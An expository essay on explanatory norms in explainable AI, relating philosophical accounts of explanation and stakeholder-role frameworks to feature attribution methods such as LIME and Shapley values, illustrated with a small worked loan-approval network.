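# Explanatory norms for machine learning models: deciding what an explanation must show

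## What an explanatory norm is

An explanatory norm is a standard for judging whether an explanation is good or bad. In machine learning, the things to be explained are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has fitted to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to read scans. A large model contains so many fitted numbers that nobody can learn why it gave a particular output by reading them, so researchers in a field called explainable AI (XAI) develop other ways to explain models.

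Older systems were easier to explain. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) discuss MYCIN, a 1970s program that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. MYCIN applied explicit rules, so a physician who doubted its advice could ask for the reasoning and get it. A modern network has no such rules, so researchers have developed several substitutes. Feature attribution scores each input by its contribution to an output. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A mechanistic explanation describes a model's internal parts and how they work together to produce its behaviour.

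All of these are called explanations, yet they rest on different ideas of what an explanation has to achieve. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions in the original papers behind some well-known methods. Four of the methods work backwards through a network, from output to input, and mark the regions of an image that mattered, but the analysis places them under four different philosophical headings. The headings are debatable ("postmodern" is an odd label for a method based on calculus), but the evidence under them is useful. It shows two methods being justified by different tests, and a method can pass either test and fail the other. Grad-CAM's inventors defended it by its ability to locate things in the image, while the inventors of Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation relied mostly on how good the resulting images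 looked.

### The four parts of a norm

Peña and Wright, introducing a 2023 issue of *Philosophical Problems in Science*, distinguish what explanations are from what makes one explanation better than another. An explanatory norm is a standard for judging which explanations are better. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, thinks that any theory of explanation must provide such a standard, because otherwise calling an account an "explanation" would only mean that people like it.

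For a norm to be usable on a machine learning model, it has to settle four things:

- the explanandum, which is the thing to be explained, such as one decision, a pattern of decisions or the way the model computes them;
- what the explanation must be true to, for instance the model's outputs or the steps inside it;
- the test that the explanation must pass, by which somebody can find out whether it is true to that;
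- what its recipient must be able to do with it, such as contest a decision or repair a fault.

An example from Craver shows why truth and usefulness to the recipient need separate entries. A neuroscience lecturer, Jon, explains the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a nerve cell sends a signal. If he tells his students that black holes inside the cell produce it, the explanation is false even if they follow it and repeat it in the exam. If his lecture is accurate but assumes background knowledge that the students lack, so that they leave confused, the explanation fails as teaching. Craver adds a case in which the class is too distracted to listen to a good lecture, and he does not blame Jon for that failure.

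The test needs its own entry because a false explanation can pass a lenient check, and nobody may be in a position to check a true one. When people accept a picture because it looks right, they have tested only whether it agrees with their expectations.

### Four accounts of what explains

Philosophers of science have argued about what an explanation must show since well before machine learning, and four of their accounts provide most of what an explanatory norm for models needs.

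The modern discussion starts with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room inside, and then climbs because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. For Hempel and Oppenheim, this explains the event because it follows logically from general laws (about the expansion of glass and mercury) together with particular facts (this tube, this water). They require that the derivation need the laws, that experiment or observation could in principle test the premises, and that the premises be true. They argue that strong evidence for the premises is not enough, because an account could then be a correct explanation and stop being one when new evidence came in. They also hold that a complete explanation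 could have served beforehand as a prediction. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed" falls short of this standard because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

Derivation is a clear test of explanation, but it is too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexamples. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and laws, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. In another example, a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but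 the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. Wesley Salmon, who devised this example, concluded that irrelevant premises do no harm to an argument but ruin an explanation.

Machine learning makes the weakness easy to see. A computer can derive an ordinary trained model's output exactly from its parameters and an input, using the model's function in place of a law. Every output therefore has a derivation, but most people would say that few have an explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, similarly argues that nobody could take in the whole history behind an output, including the training data, and that much of it would be irrelevant, depending on the question.

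James Woodward's account deals with relevance directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets it out, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or would change how probable the different values of E are. An intervention is a clean experimental change, one that affects E, if at all, only by way of C. To explain E is then to give information that answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The example is the electric field around a long straight wire with its charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the field is

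E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a physical constant. One can derive this from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire, and Hempel would have been content with that. Woodward asks for something more, and the derivation has it: the same law and the same method also give the field for a wire that someone bends into a loop or flattens into a plane. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, because repainting the wire would leave the field as it was. Jones's pills drop out in the same way, since he would not become pregnant without them either. The flagpole comes out right too. Throw extra light on the shadow and the pole stays as tall as it was.

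An explanation of this kind holds only within a range. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far one stretches it, but stretching it too far breaks it. Woodward does not dismiss such a limited regularity, but anyone who relies on it needs to know where it stops holding. Likewise, a statement about how a model's output would respond to a change in its input may hold for small changes and fail for large ones.

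For Craver, an explanation describes the mechanism that lies between cause and effect. He and the philosophers he works with define a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activity produces the thing to be explained. An explanation of the action potential, for example, describes the cell membrane, its channels, the sodium and potassium ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. This standard can give a different verdict from Woodward's on the same finding. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery, which answers a what-if question about as well as anything can and so satisfies Woodward. But the trial doesn't show how the drug works, so by Craver's standard it barely begins to explain the recovery. The two accounts are still compatible, and Craver borrows from Woodward to say what a causal relation is.

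Philosophers disagree about how much of a mechanism an explanation must describe. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's mathematical model of the action potential gave ion channels a role but did not specify what opens and closes them at the molecular level, so Craver calls it a mechanism sketch. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse. This is a practical question for a network with a very large number of parts, since no one could use a complete description of it.

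*The Scientific Image* (1980), by Bas van Fraassen, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Someone who asks such a question wants to know why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives, and assumes that a relevant answer must bear some particular relation to the topic. The wording of the question doesn't fully show the alternatives or the relation. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor is warped when the one beside it is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight last week. In a power station where the conductor's shape has a purpose, the asker may want to know that purpose rather than any causes.

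The quality of an explanation can depend on context, even when the event being explained stays the same. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) illustrates this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at anything red and nothing else. If Sophie pecks at a scarlet patch, "because it was scarlet" is true, but it wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at a crimson one, so "because it was red" is better. But if the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches, "because it was scarlet" no longer misleads the listener, because there are no patches in other shades of red.

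Van Fraassen suggested that a shadow can sometimes explain the height of the tower that casts it, a view most philosophers were unwilling to accept. In his example, the owner built the tower to a certain height so that its shadow would have a certain length. Philip Kitcher and Salmon answered that the owner's wish for such a shadow explains the height. They also objected more generally that van Fraassen places no limit on what may count as relevant, so the position of the stars could "explain" the hour of a person's death for anyone who chose to regard the two as connected. One can reply that current science rules the stars out, but then the limit comes mostly from current science and little from the theory of explanation.

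An explanatory norm needs only the part of van Fraassen's account that his critics can accept. The person who asks chooses the contrast, and with it the explanandum, but once the contrast is fixed, the answer is not up to them. In Räz's example, someone asks which inputs close to their own would have had a different result. The meaning of "close" allows some latitude, but the answer must still be based on the model's actual decision boundary.

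### Structures in the world and understanding in the head

These accounts reflect a deeper disagreement about what sort of thing an explanation is. On the ontic view, which Salmon defended and Craver shares, an explanation is a structure in the world, so the flow of ions across a nerve cell's membrane explained the action potential before there were any neuroscientists. On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation that produces understanding, such as a text, a diagram or a mental model. Craver argues, partly from grammar, that the word has both senses. We can say that Jon explains the action potential or that the flow of ions explains it, but "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" makes no sense.

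The ontic view has some difficulty accounting for norms. Wright and van Eck, in *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018), object that physical things do not aim at being good, and Craver himself wrote in 2007 that explanations in the ontic sense are neither right nor wrong. Craver therefore applies the norm to the text. A lecture or a diagram conveys explanatory information if and only if it describes the structure that does the explaining. Bokulich, in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), rejects the ontic view outright, arguing that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of a phenomenon within a particular research programme.

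Peña and Wright hold that this dispute has to be settled first, because we can't tell good explanations from bad without knowing what explanations are. That seems too strict for explanations of models. Whichever side is right, one person gives another a chart or a paragraph, and we can ask whether it matches the model and whether the reader can use it. Others in the debate have moved in this direction. Oleksowicz argues in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation* that science needs both ontic and epistemic norms, and Hochstein argues in *Dimensions of explanation* that every scientific explanation has communicative, representational and ontic dimensions. In a four-part norm, the ontic demand is what the explanation must be true to, and the epistemic demand is what its recipient must be able to do.

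According to Räz, both demands are in tension because people can grasp an explanation only if it leaves things out or deliberately distorts them, and each distortion makes the explanation less true.

### A loan model and one refusal

A small example, which needs three terms, will let us compare different explanations of the same decision. Training is the process that sets the numbers in a model. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications and whether the borrower repaid, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the model's predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. A hidden unit is a part of a neural network between the inputs and the output. It multiplies each value it receives by a trained number, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total on. Many hidden units first apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the total. This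 function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

The loan model has three inputs. I is the applicant's yearly income and D is her debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and Y is the number of years she has spent in her current job. Two hidden units feed a score:

- h1 = max(0, I − D)
- h2 = max(0, Y − 2)
- score = h1 + h2

The model approves the loan if the score is 3 or more. The unit h1 measures how far income exceeds debt, and h2 counts the years in the job beyond the first two. The network uses only a few whole numbers so a reader can check every calculation by hand. A real lender's network would have many more numbers, learned in training.

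The applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 30,000 and started her job a year ago, so I = 4, D = 3 and Y = 1. Then h1 = max(0, 4 − 3) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. Her score is 1, and the model rejects her application.

Räz discusses a question of the form "Why did the model refuse her?" and observes that, as it stands, it covers the entire history that led to the prediction. People who ask it usually want something narrower, which could be any of at least three things.

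They may want to know what counted against her. Her income, her debt and her short time in the job all went into the score, so the explanation has to show how much each contributed, with one number for each input. Shapley values, from game theory, are one way to calculate these numbers. The explanation also needs something to compare her with, because a debt of 30,000 euros counts against an applicant only relative to some other debt she might have had.

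The applicant may care less about each input's share in the result than about what would have changed it. An explanation would then describe an altered application that the model would have approved, usually the one with the smallest change from hers. Running the altered application through the model shows whether it would be approved, but not whether she can make the change. She might be able to pay off some debt, for example, but she cannot change when she started her job.

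An engineer who has to vouch for the model may instead be asking how it reached this refusal. The answer then has to mention h1 and h2 and accurately describe the steps the model carries out. Comparing outputs will not show whether the answer is right, because a model with quite different parts could approve and refuse exactly the same people. The test has to involve the model's internals, as interchange interventions do by taking an internal value from one run and putting it into another.

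A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. McDonnell imagines a system that rejects an applicant, P, and an explanation that P's employment contract is too short. The contract did count against P, but the system learned from biased records and would have rejected P anyway because of P's ethnicity. If P treats the explanation as advice and gets a longer contract, the system will still reject P. McDonnell proposes including the contrast in the question. If P asks why the system rejected the application rather than accepting it, the length of the contract is no longer a sufficient answer, and the explanation is more likely to reveal the role of ethnicity.

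All three readings of the applicant's question take the loan model for granted. Räz points out that she could also ask why the lender used this model when another might have decided differently. An applicant who thinks it arbitrary to give no credit for the first two years in a job is asking that question, and no analysis of her own income, debt and employment will answer it.

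## Finding out who is asking and what they need to know

The applicant refused by the loan model and the engineer who has to vouch for it ask about the same few lines of arithmetic, but they want to use the answer for different things. Researchers who start from this difference recommend first identifying the person's role in relation to the model and the task that comes with it, then working out which question the person needs answered to do that task, and finally working out what an answer must mention.

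A bank teller who types applications into the loan model is an easy case. She needs to know what goes in each field to enter them correctly. The answer must tell her that income goes in as tens of thousands of euros, but it need not mention hidden units. If she types 40,000 for our applicant instead of 4, h1 comes out at 39,997 and the model approves the loan.

### Six roles around a lender's model

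Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They distinguish six roles, and a loan application is one of their examples:

- Creators build or own the model. They may be the lender's own staff or an outside developer.
- Operators give the model its inputs and receive its outputs, as the bank's customer-facing staff do.
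- Executors make the decisions that the model informs. At the bank these are senior employees, because they set the rule that the staff at the counter apply.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom those decisions affect, here the applicant.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, such as earlier borrowers.
- Examiners audit or investigate the model, as a financial regulator or ombudsman might.

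People in different roles have different goals. Creators want the model to be more accurate, cheaper to run or less biased. An examiner investigating last year's refusal needs the explanation that the lender would have given then, so the lender must store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly. A data-subject may want the lender to delete her records and may want to know what that would achieve. Deleting them doesn't change a neural network until somebody retrains it, but it immediately changes a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with stored ones.

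Some of these goals conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, and the lender may fear that an applicant who knows too much will game the model. Tomsett and colleagues expect the model's owners to decide how much each role gets to see, and suggest that the list of roles could help them plan that access.

### From a role to a question

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) adopts these six roles and asks what the person in each role has to know. He begins with a definition of opacity from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations in science. A system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". The same model can therefore be opaque to the applicant and transparent to the engineer, or the other way round.

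Humphreys said little about what these elements are. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, or a momentary state of the system. It is epistemically relevant if the agent knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Read strictly, this would make opacity impossible, because agents would already know every element that counts as relevant. He presumably means that the agent could cite the element once they knew it. On that reading, the definition accounts for why developers can look up every parameter of a network and still ask for an explanation. They could seldom cite those parameters to explain what the network does.

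Zednik sorts the elements using three levels of analysis from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. The computational level covers what a system does and why that is appropriate in its environment. The algorithmic level covers how the system does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware it happens.

To say what a model does, one states f, the function that takes the system from its input state to its output state. In the loan model, f is the calculation that turns I, D and Y into a score and a decision, so anyone who can state it can say what the model does with any application. To answer a why-question in Zednik's sense, one has to show that f corresponds to f′, a regularity in the world outside the model. Here f′ is a regularity between people's actual incomes, debts and years in a job and their repayment of loans. Our applicant scores 1, which is the "what".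 The "why" would be that borrowers in her position have tended to fall behind with their payments. If the lender's records show no such tendency, the model still has an f, but nobody can justify it in this way.

Zednik assigns the questions to the roles as follows.

| Role | At the bank | Question | What an answer must mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | teller | what | the inputs to enter and the outputs that come back |
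| Executor | back-office employee | why | what an output indicates about the applicant's financial risk |
| Decision-subject | applicant | why | the facts about her that contributed to the outcome |
| Data-subject | earlier borrower | why | which personal information the system represents |
| Examiner | regulator | why | whether the system links, say, a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Creator | engineer | how, where | the steps between input and output, and the hardware that carries them out |

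Answering a how-question seldom requires describing individual parameters. In Zednik's illustration, a risk model combines its inputs into something like character traits, and it classes an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky. Finding that category would help an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour. Creators usually ask where-questions too, although a data-subject may want to know which country a company stores her data in, because laws differ between countries.

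### Looking out at the world

Only the creators in this table routinely have to look inside the model. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects mostly need to look at the environment in which the model learned and in which the lender uses it. Zednik finds this surprising, given that such models are so often called black boxes.

He illustrates this with a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. In the training photographs, all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network classified them correctly by recognising the weather. A commander deciding whether to fire needs to know this, and can use it without knowing anything about the network's layers.

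*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which users cared more about understanding a model's inputs than its internals. The review also stresses that people need to know how a feature relates to the outcome, how it was measured and what range of values it can take. Our applicant would want to know, for example, whether "years in her current job" includes a promotion within the same firm.

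But the tank story shows that examining the world outside the model isn't enough. In the training photographs, sunshine and friendly tanks always appeared together, so nobody could tell from the photographs which of the two the network was tracking. Finding out requires testing the network, for instance by showing it a friendly tank on a cloudy day. The answer to the commander's question is only about tanks and weather, but the evidence for it comes from the model. This is another reason to specify a norm's test separately.

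Zednik bases his case for limiting decision-subjects to why-questions partly on European data protection law and partly on ownership. He reasons that people own their data, while the company owns the data structures and processes that handle them. This may explain what a company will agree to disclose, but it doesn't show what the applicant needs to know. She might ask what would have got her the loan. If she pays off 20,000 euros, D falls to 1, h1 rises to 3 and the model approves. That calculation uses f alone, so by Zednik's definitions it answers a what-question, the kind he assigns to operators. She may have no interest in whether the model has learned a true regularity about borrowers.

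### How well three techniques answer

Zednik grades three techniques by the questions they can answer, so a technique may work well for one role and badly for another.

Heatmaps highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Zednik's main example is Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, which gives each unit a share of the responsibility for the result. Heatmaps are good for answering what-questions. If the bank's risk score looks absurdly high, a teller who first checks the inputs with the most responsibility will find a wrongly formatted date of birth sooner than if she had started with the spelling of the surname. Engineers can use heatmaps to see which inputs they could drop, and hackers can use them to find small changes that will fool the system.

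Heatmaps are less dependable for why-questions. They help only if the highlighted pixels look like something a person recognises, such as a handwritten 2 in an image the network has read as a 2. Machine learning is good at picking up subtle correlations that people have no name for, and in those cases there may be nothing to recognise. Even when the pixels do look familiar, they may only match what the viewer expected to see.

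A feature detector is a unit, or a small group of units, that responds reliably to one feature, is more or less the only one to do so, and has a real influence on the output. Zednik's example is a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate photorealistic scenes, including churches. They found units that corresponded to trees, and switching these off or on removed or added trees without spoiling the rest of the image. They also improved the pictures by disabling units that produced some unwanted textures. Zednik considers this close to an ideal answer to a how-question, because it lets a creator intervene. If the units are implemented in dedicated hardware, it can also answer a where-question. But the technique works only when a few units are responsible for a feature, and in many networks that responsibility is spread over a whole layer.

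Diagnostic classifiers are secondary networks trained to recover a particular piece of information from another network's hidden units. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) used them on networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One can work out such a sum by finishing each bracket before using it, or by keeping a running total and flipping signs on the way. After reading the 3, a network that finishes brackets should hold −1 (from 2 − 3), and one that keeps a running total should hold 6 (from 5 − 2 + 3). The classifiers' readings fitted the running total better. Zednik counts this as an answer to a how-question, though a weaker one than a feature detector gives, since it is not clear how anyone could use a classifier's reading to change what the network does. The investigators also had to think of both strategies beforehand, and a network could be using one they had not considered.

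### What people want and how to judge what they get

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) starts from what people want rather than the questions they ask. It reviews more than 100 publications and identifies 29 "desiderata", things people want from a system and hope explanations will help them get. It assigns these to five classes of stakeholder and discusses two for each. Users want a system that is usable and that they can trust to the right degree. Developers want to verify that it works and improve its performance. Affected parties, such as loan applicants, want it to be fair and ethical. Deployers, who decide to bring the system into use, want it to be accepted and to comply with the law. Regulators want it to be trustworthy and want to know who is accountable when it goes wrong.

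These classes don't fully match Tomsett's six roles. For example, none of the roles corresponds to the deployer, and data-subjects have no class of their own. The assignment of desiderata to classes also has a weak empirical basis. Where a publication did not say whose desideratum it was discussing, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense, and they note that most of their sources only claim that explanations help.

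Their most useful distinction is between two ways of satisfying a desideratum. Fairness is satisfied "substantially" if the model is fair and "epistemically" if the person can find out whether it is. Explanations mainly contribute to the second. For example, an applicant may learn from an excellent explanation that the model is unfair.

A list of desiderata is not enough to determine what a good explanation looks like. For example, a reassuring falsehood might satisfy a deployer who wants the system to be accepted. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) instead sorts explanations by the criteria for judging them. He uses two axes, mechanistic to social and particular to general, which give four types.

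| | Mechanistic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Particular | Diagnostic: what in the model led to this output | Explication: whether this person can understand the output |
| General | Expectation: what the model tends to do | Role: whether the model's use suits its social setting |

People can use each type of explanation to decide where to intervene, and Yao would judge it by how well the intervention works. Someone who wants a different output uses a diagnostic explanation to intervene on the trained model. Someone who wants guarantees about the model's general behaviour may have to choose another architecture. If customers do not understand the output, its presentation needs to change, and if the model should not be making the decision, the remedy is a human reviewer or a regulation.

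Yao applies this to Langer's desiderata and finds that they require different types of explanation. Restoring accountability requires a diagnostic explanation of the error and a role explanation of the setting in which it did harm. Helping users trust a system to the right degree requires an explication that they can follow and an expectation of how robust the system is. An explanation that serves either desideratum must therefore meet two standards. The types also depend on each other, because an explication that everybody understands is of little use unless an accurate diagnosis supports it. Yao compares diagnostics to a flight recorder, which investigators need but which contains no information about maintenance crews or operating procedures.

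Some of his classifications are doubtful. He lists heatmaps and Shapley values under mechanistic explanation, though they score inputs and don't show the steps between input and output. He also lists regulations and human reviewers under role explanations, but these are surely ways of governing a model rather than explaining it. Still, the role type covers the applicant who asks why the lender uses this model at all. Zednik's four questions hardly cover this, since a model can track a real pattern that a lender ought not to use.

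### Whether the role settles the question

All these schemes assume that we can roughly infer what someone needs from their role. Examiners are a good test of this assumption. Zednik gives them why-questions in the body of his paper but how-questions in its conclusion. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), a recent guide for practitioners, is also inconsistent. It matches explanation methods to developers, operators, validators and subjects. It says that validators, who are auditors and compliance officers, may need to understand a model's internal mechanisms, but its table of methods lists circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a network's components, only for developers. The inconsistency is understandable, because what an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who checks whether refusals fall more heavily on one group can work from inputs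 and outputs, but one who wants to know whether the model has a hidden unit that stands in for ethnicity has to look inside it.

People also move between roles. Tomsett and his colleagues could not agree on who the executor is when a doctor uses a diagnostic system, because the doctor recommends the treatment and the patient decides whether to have it. Dhar and colleagues point out that a developer becomes a validator when she audits her own model. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), Hoffman and colleagues found in interviews with a range of stakeholders that they took up different viewpoints at different times, including those of roles they did not hold. A loan officer may well do this when she wonders what an applicant will ask.

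Two people in the same role can need different things. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day and automatically blocks suspicious ones. The paper classes both fraud analysts and customer service agents as operational users, though they do different jobs. The analysts need to see which features led to a block so that they can quickly override it if it is wrong. Zednik mentions in a footnote that people in the same role differ in background and training, but does not pursue the point.

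Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) base their scheme in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* on these differences. They separate what a person knows from what the person needs. Knowledge may be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it may concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but a good deal about how banks treat people like her. Needs come at three levels. The first consists of the long-term goals of understanding and trusting the model, which underlie nearly all the other needs. The second consists of seven objectives, such as improving the model, justifying an action and contesting a decision, and the third consists of the immediate tasks that serve those objectives.

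A single task can serve several objectives. Detecting discriminatory behaviour helps an applicant contest a refusal, a bank decide how much weight to give the score, and a regulator check compliance. People in the same role can also have different tasks. Of two applicants with the same income, debt, time in the job and score, one may want to know how to qualify next year while the other suspects discrimination. Identifying a small change to the application would help the first but not the second, whose explanandum is the pattern of decisions across many people, which her own case cannot show. The role is therefore only a first guess at the task, and the task determines the question.

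To try out their scheme, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers about interpretability and its users. Twenty-one discussed improving a model and 21 discussed justifying actions, but only seven discussed contesting a decision and six discussed knowing how a system uses one's data. Most papers on the last two objectives made legal arguments that people have these needs, and few developed methods to meet them. Researchers had built little for applicants and data subjects, though both appear in every list of roles.

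Some later studies have asked people directly, though few compare roles. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) finds a lack of systematic comparisons for generative AI and notes that most existing research comes from North America and Europe. In finance, *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) draws on 20 interviews from April to November 2025. The interviewers asked people about their role and, separately, for which tasks explanations mattered more, which is sensible if a person's role doesn't always determine their task.

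*Explanation Navigator* (2026) is another interview study, and it is closer to our loan model because it concerns a credit score. Participants looked, one at a time, at explanations of the score that an AI system gave to an applicant called Alex. The researchers asked them, among other things, whether a higher value of some feature would raise or lower his score, what Alex could change to reach a score of 50, and what score a second applicant would get. Participants then chose an explanation to examine further and asked the system their own questions, which it answered with more explanations. This design lets people in the same role ask for different things, whereas a designer who went by role alone would have given them all the same explanation. However, the participants were reasoning about Alex and had no loan of their own at stake. Suresh and colleagues had warned that studies of loan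 explanations may mislead if participants lack the personal knowledge that real applicants have.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, also uses a hypothetical credit scenario. Its researchers did not have the time or resources to observe a real bank. So there is some evidence that people's needs vary within a role, but little about which questions come up at real lenders, or how often.

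Technical knowledge does not remove the need to ask people what they need to know. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* cites a study that observed data scientists using popular attribution tools and found that the charts often gave them a false sense of security, even though they had the right role and training for the tools.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) points out that all the questions people ask are about the same model. Their answers can therefore be checked for consistency with each other, a check that no list of roles provides. The lender may tell the applicant that her debt counted against her and tell the engineer that h1 subtracts D from I, and these answers are consistent. If the lender also told the regulator that the model ignores debt, at least one of the three explanations would be false, however well it suited the recipient's role.

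## Judging a feature attribution

A feature attribution would give our applicant one number for her income, one for her debt and one for her single year in the job. Under the norm, these numbers must describe how the model's output responds to its inputs and divide the output fairly among them. The attribution doesn't need to include h1 or h2, because she isn't asking how the model works. A good attribution lets her tell which facts about her counted most against her.

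Of two popular attribution methods, LIME describes how the model behaves near one input, while Shapley values divide the model's output among the input features.

### A straight line near one application

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It needs no access to the model's internals. The method generates many altered versions of an input, runs each of them through the model, and fits a simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. This simpler model is the surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. In a common form, LIME chooses the weights w and a constant c that minimise

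Σ π(z) · (f(z) − c − w·z)² + λ‖w‖²

where f is the model, z runs over the altered inputs, π(z) gives more influence to those close to the original, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. Implementations vary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a version that draws 100 altered inputs from a bell curve centred on the original.

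The first term adds up the surrogate's errors, so it measures fidelity, how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. One way to express fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

To judge the value of such a score, we can hold our applicant's income and debt fixed and vary only her years in the job. The model gives her a score of 1 at 0, 1 and 2 years, so the surrogate fitted to this range is a flat line with no error, and its weight for years is 0. From 0 to 4 years, the scores are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. If all five count equally and there is no penalty, the best-fitting line rises by half a point a year and has an R² of 0.78. (A penalty of λ = 1 would lower the slope to about 0.45.) The line for the wider range misses all five scores, though it may still be useful as a deliberate simplification. If the applicant relied on it, she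 would expect to need almost four more years in the job to reach a score of 3, but she would need only three.

The flat surrogate line has the better fidelity, but it doesn't show that the applicant could ever get the loan by staying in her job. A fidelity score measures how closely a surrogate matches the model only within the neighbourhood chosen for it.

### Dividing up the score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for the members of a coalition to share what they earn together. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies his formula to models by treating the inputs as the members and the output as the earnings. It needs a baseline, the reference input against which the attribution measures the actual one. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The Shapley value of input j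 is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In words, start with the baseline application and replace its values with hers, one input at a time. Note how much the score changes when it is j's turn, and average that change over all possible orders.

The case for calling this division fair rests on four axioms:

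- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference, so φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b), where x is the applicant and b the baseline.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: an input that never makes a difference gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ = 0.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two, so φⱼ(v + w) = φⱼ(v) + φⱼ(w).

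Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies all four.

Suppose the lender compares our applicant with Ruth, who got her loan. Ruth earns 50,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has been in her job for four years, so I = 5, D = 1, Y = 4 and her score is 6. Replacing Ruth's income with our applicant's lowers the score by 1, whichever other inputs have already been replaced. Replacing the debt lowers it by 2, and so does replacing the years in the job. The Shapley values are −1, −2 and −2, which add up to −5, the difference between our applicant's score of 1 and Ruth's score of 6.

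The order made no difference there, but it can. Ines earns 20,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has also been in her job for four years, which gives her a score of 3. If income changes first, h1 rises from 1 to 3, and our applicant's debt then lowers it to 1, so income gets +2 and debt gets −2. If debt changes first, h1 falls from 1 to 0, where the ReLU stops it, and income then raises it to 1, so debt gets −1 and income gets +1. The formula averages the two orders, giving income +1.5 and debt −1.5. This is a sensible way to split a joint effect, but it is a convention, and nothing inside the model has the value 1.5.

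### What the baseline decides

The four axioms determine how to divide a difference once somebody has picked the baseline, but not which baseline to pick. Omar, another successful applicant, earns 30,000 euros, owes 20,000 and has been in his job for six years. His score is 5.

| Our applicant compared with | Difference in score | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (I = 5, D = 1, Y = 4) | −5 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
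| Omar (I = 3, D = 2, Y = 6) | −4 | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Ines (I = 2, D = 1, Y = 4) | −2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Ruth and Omar, averaged | −4.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

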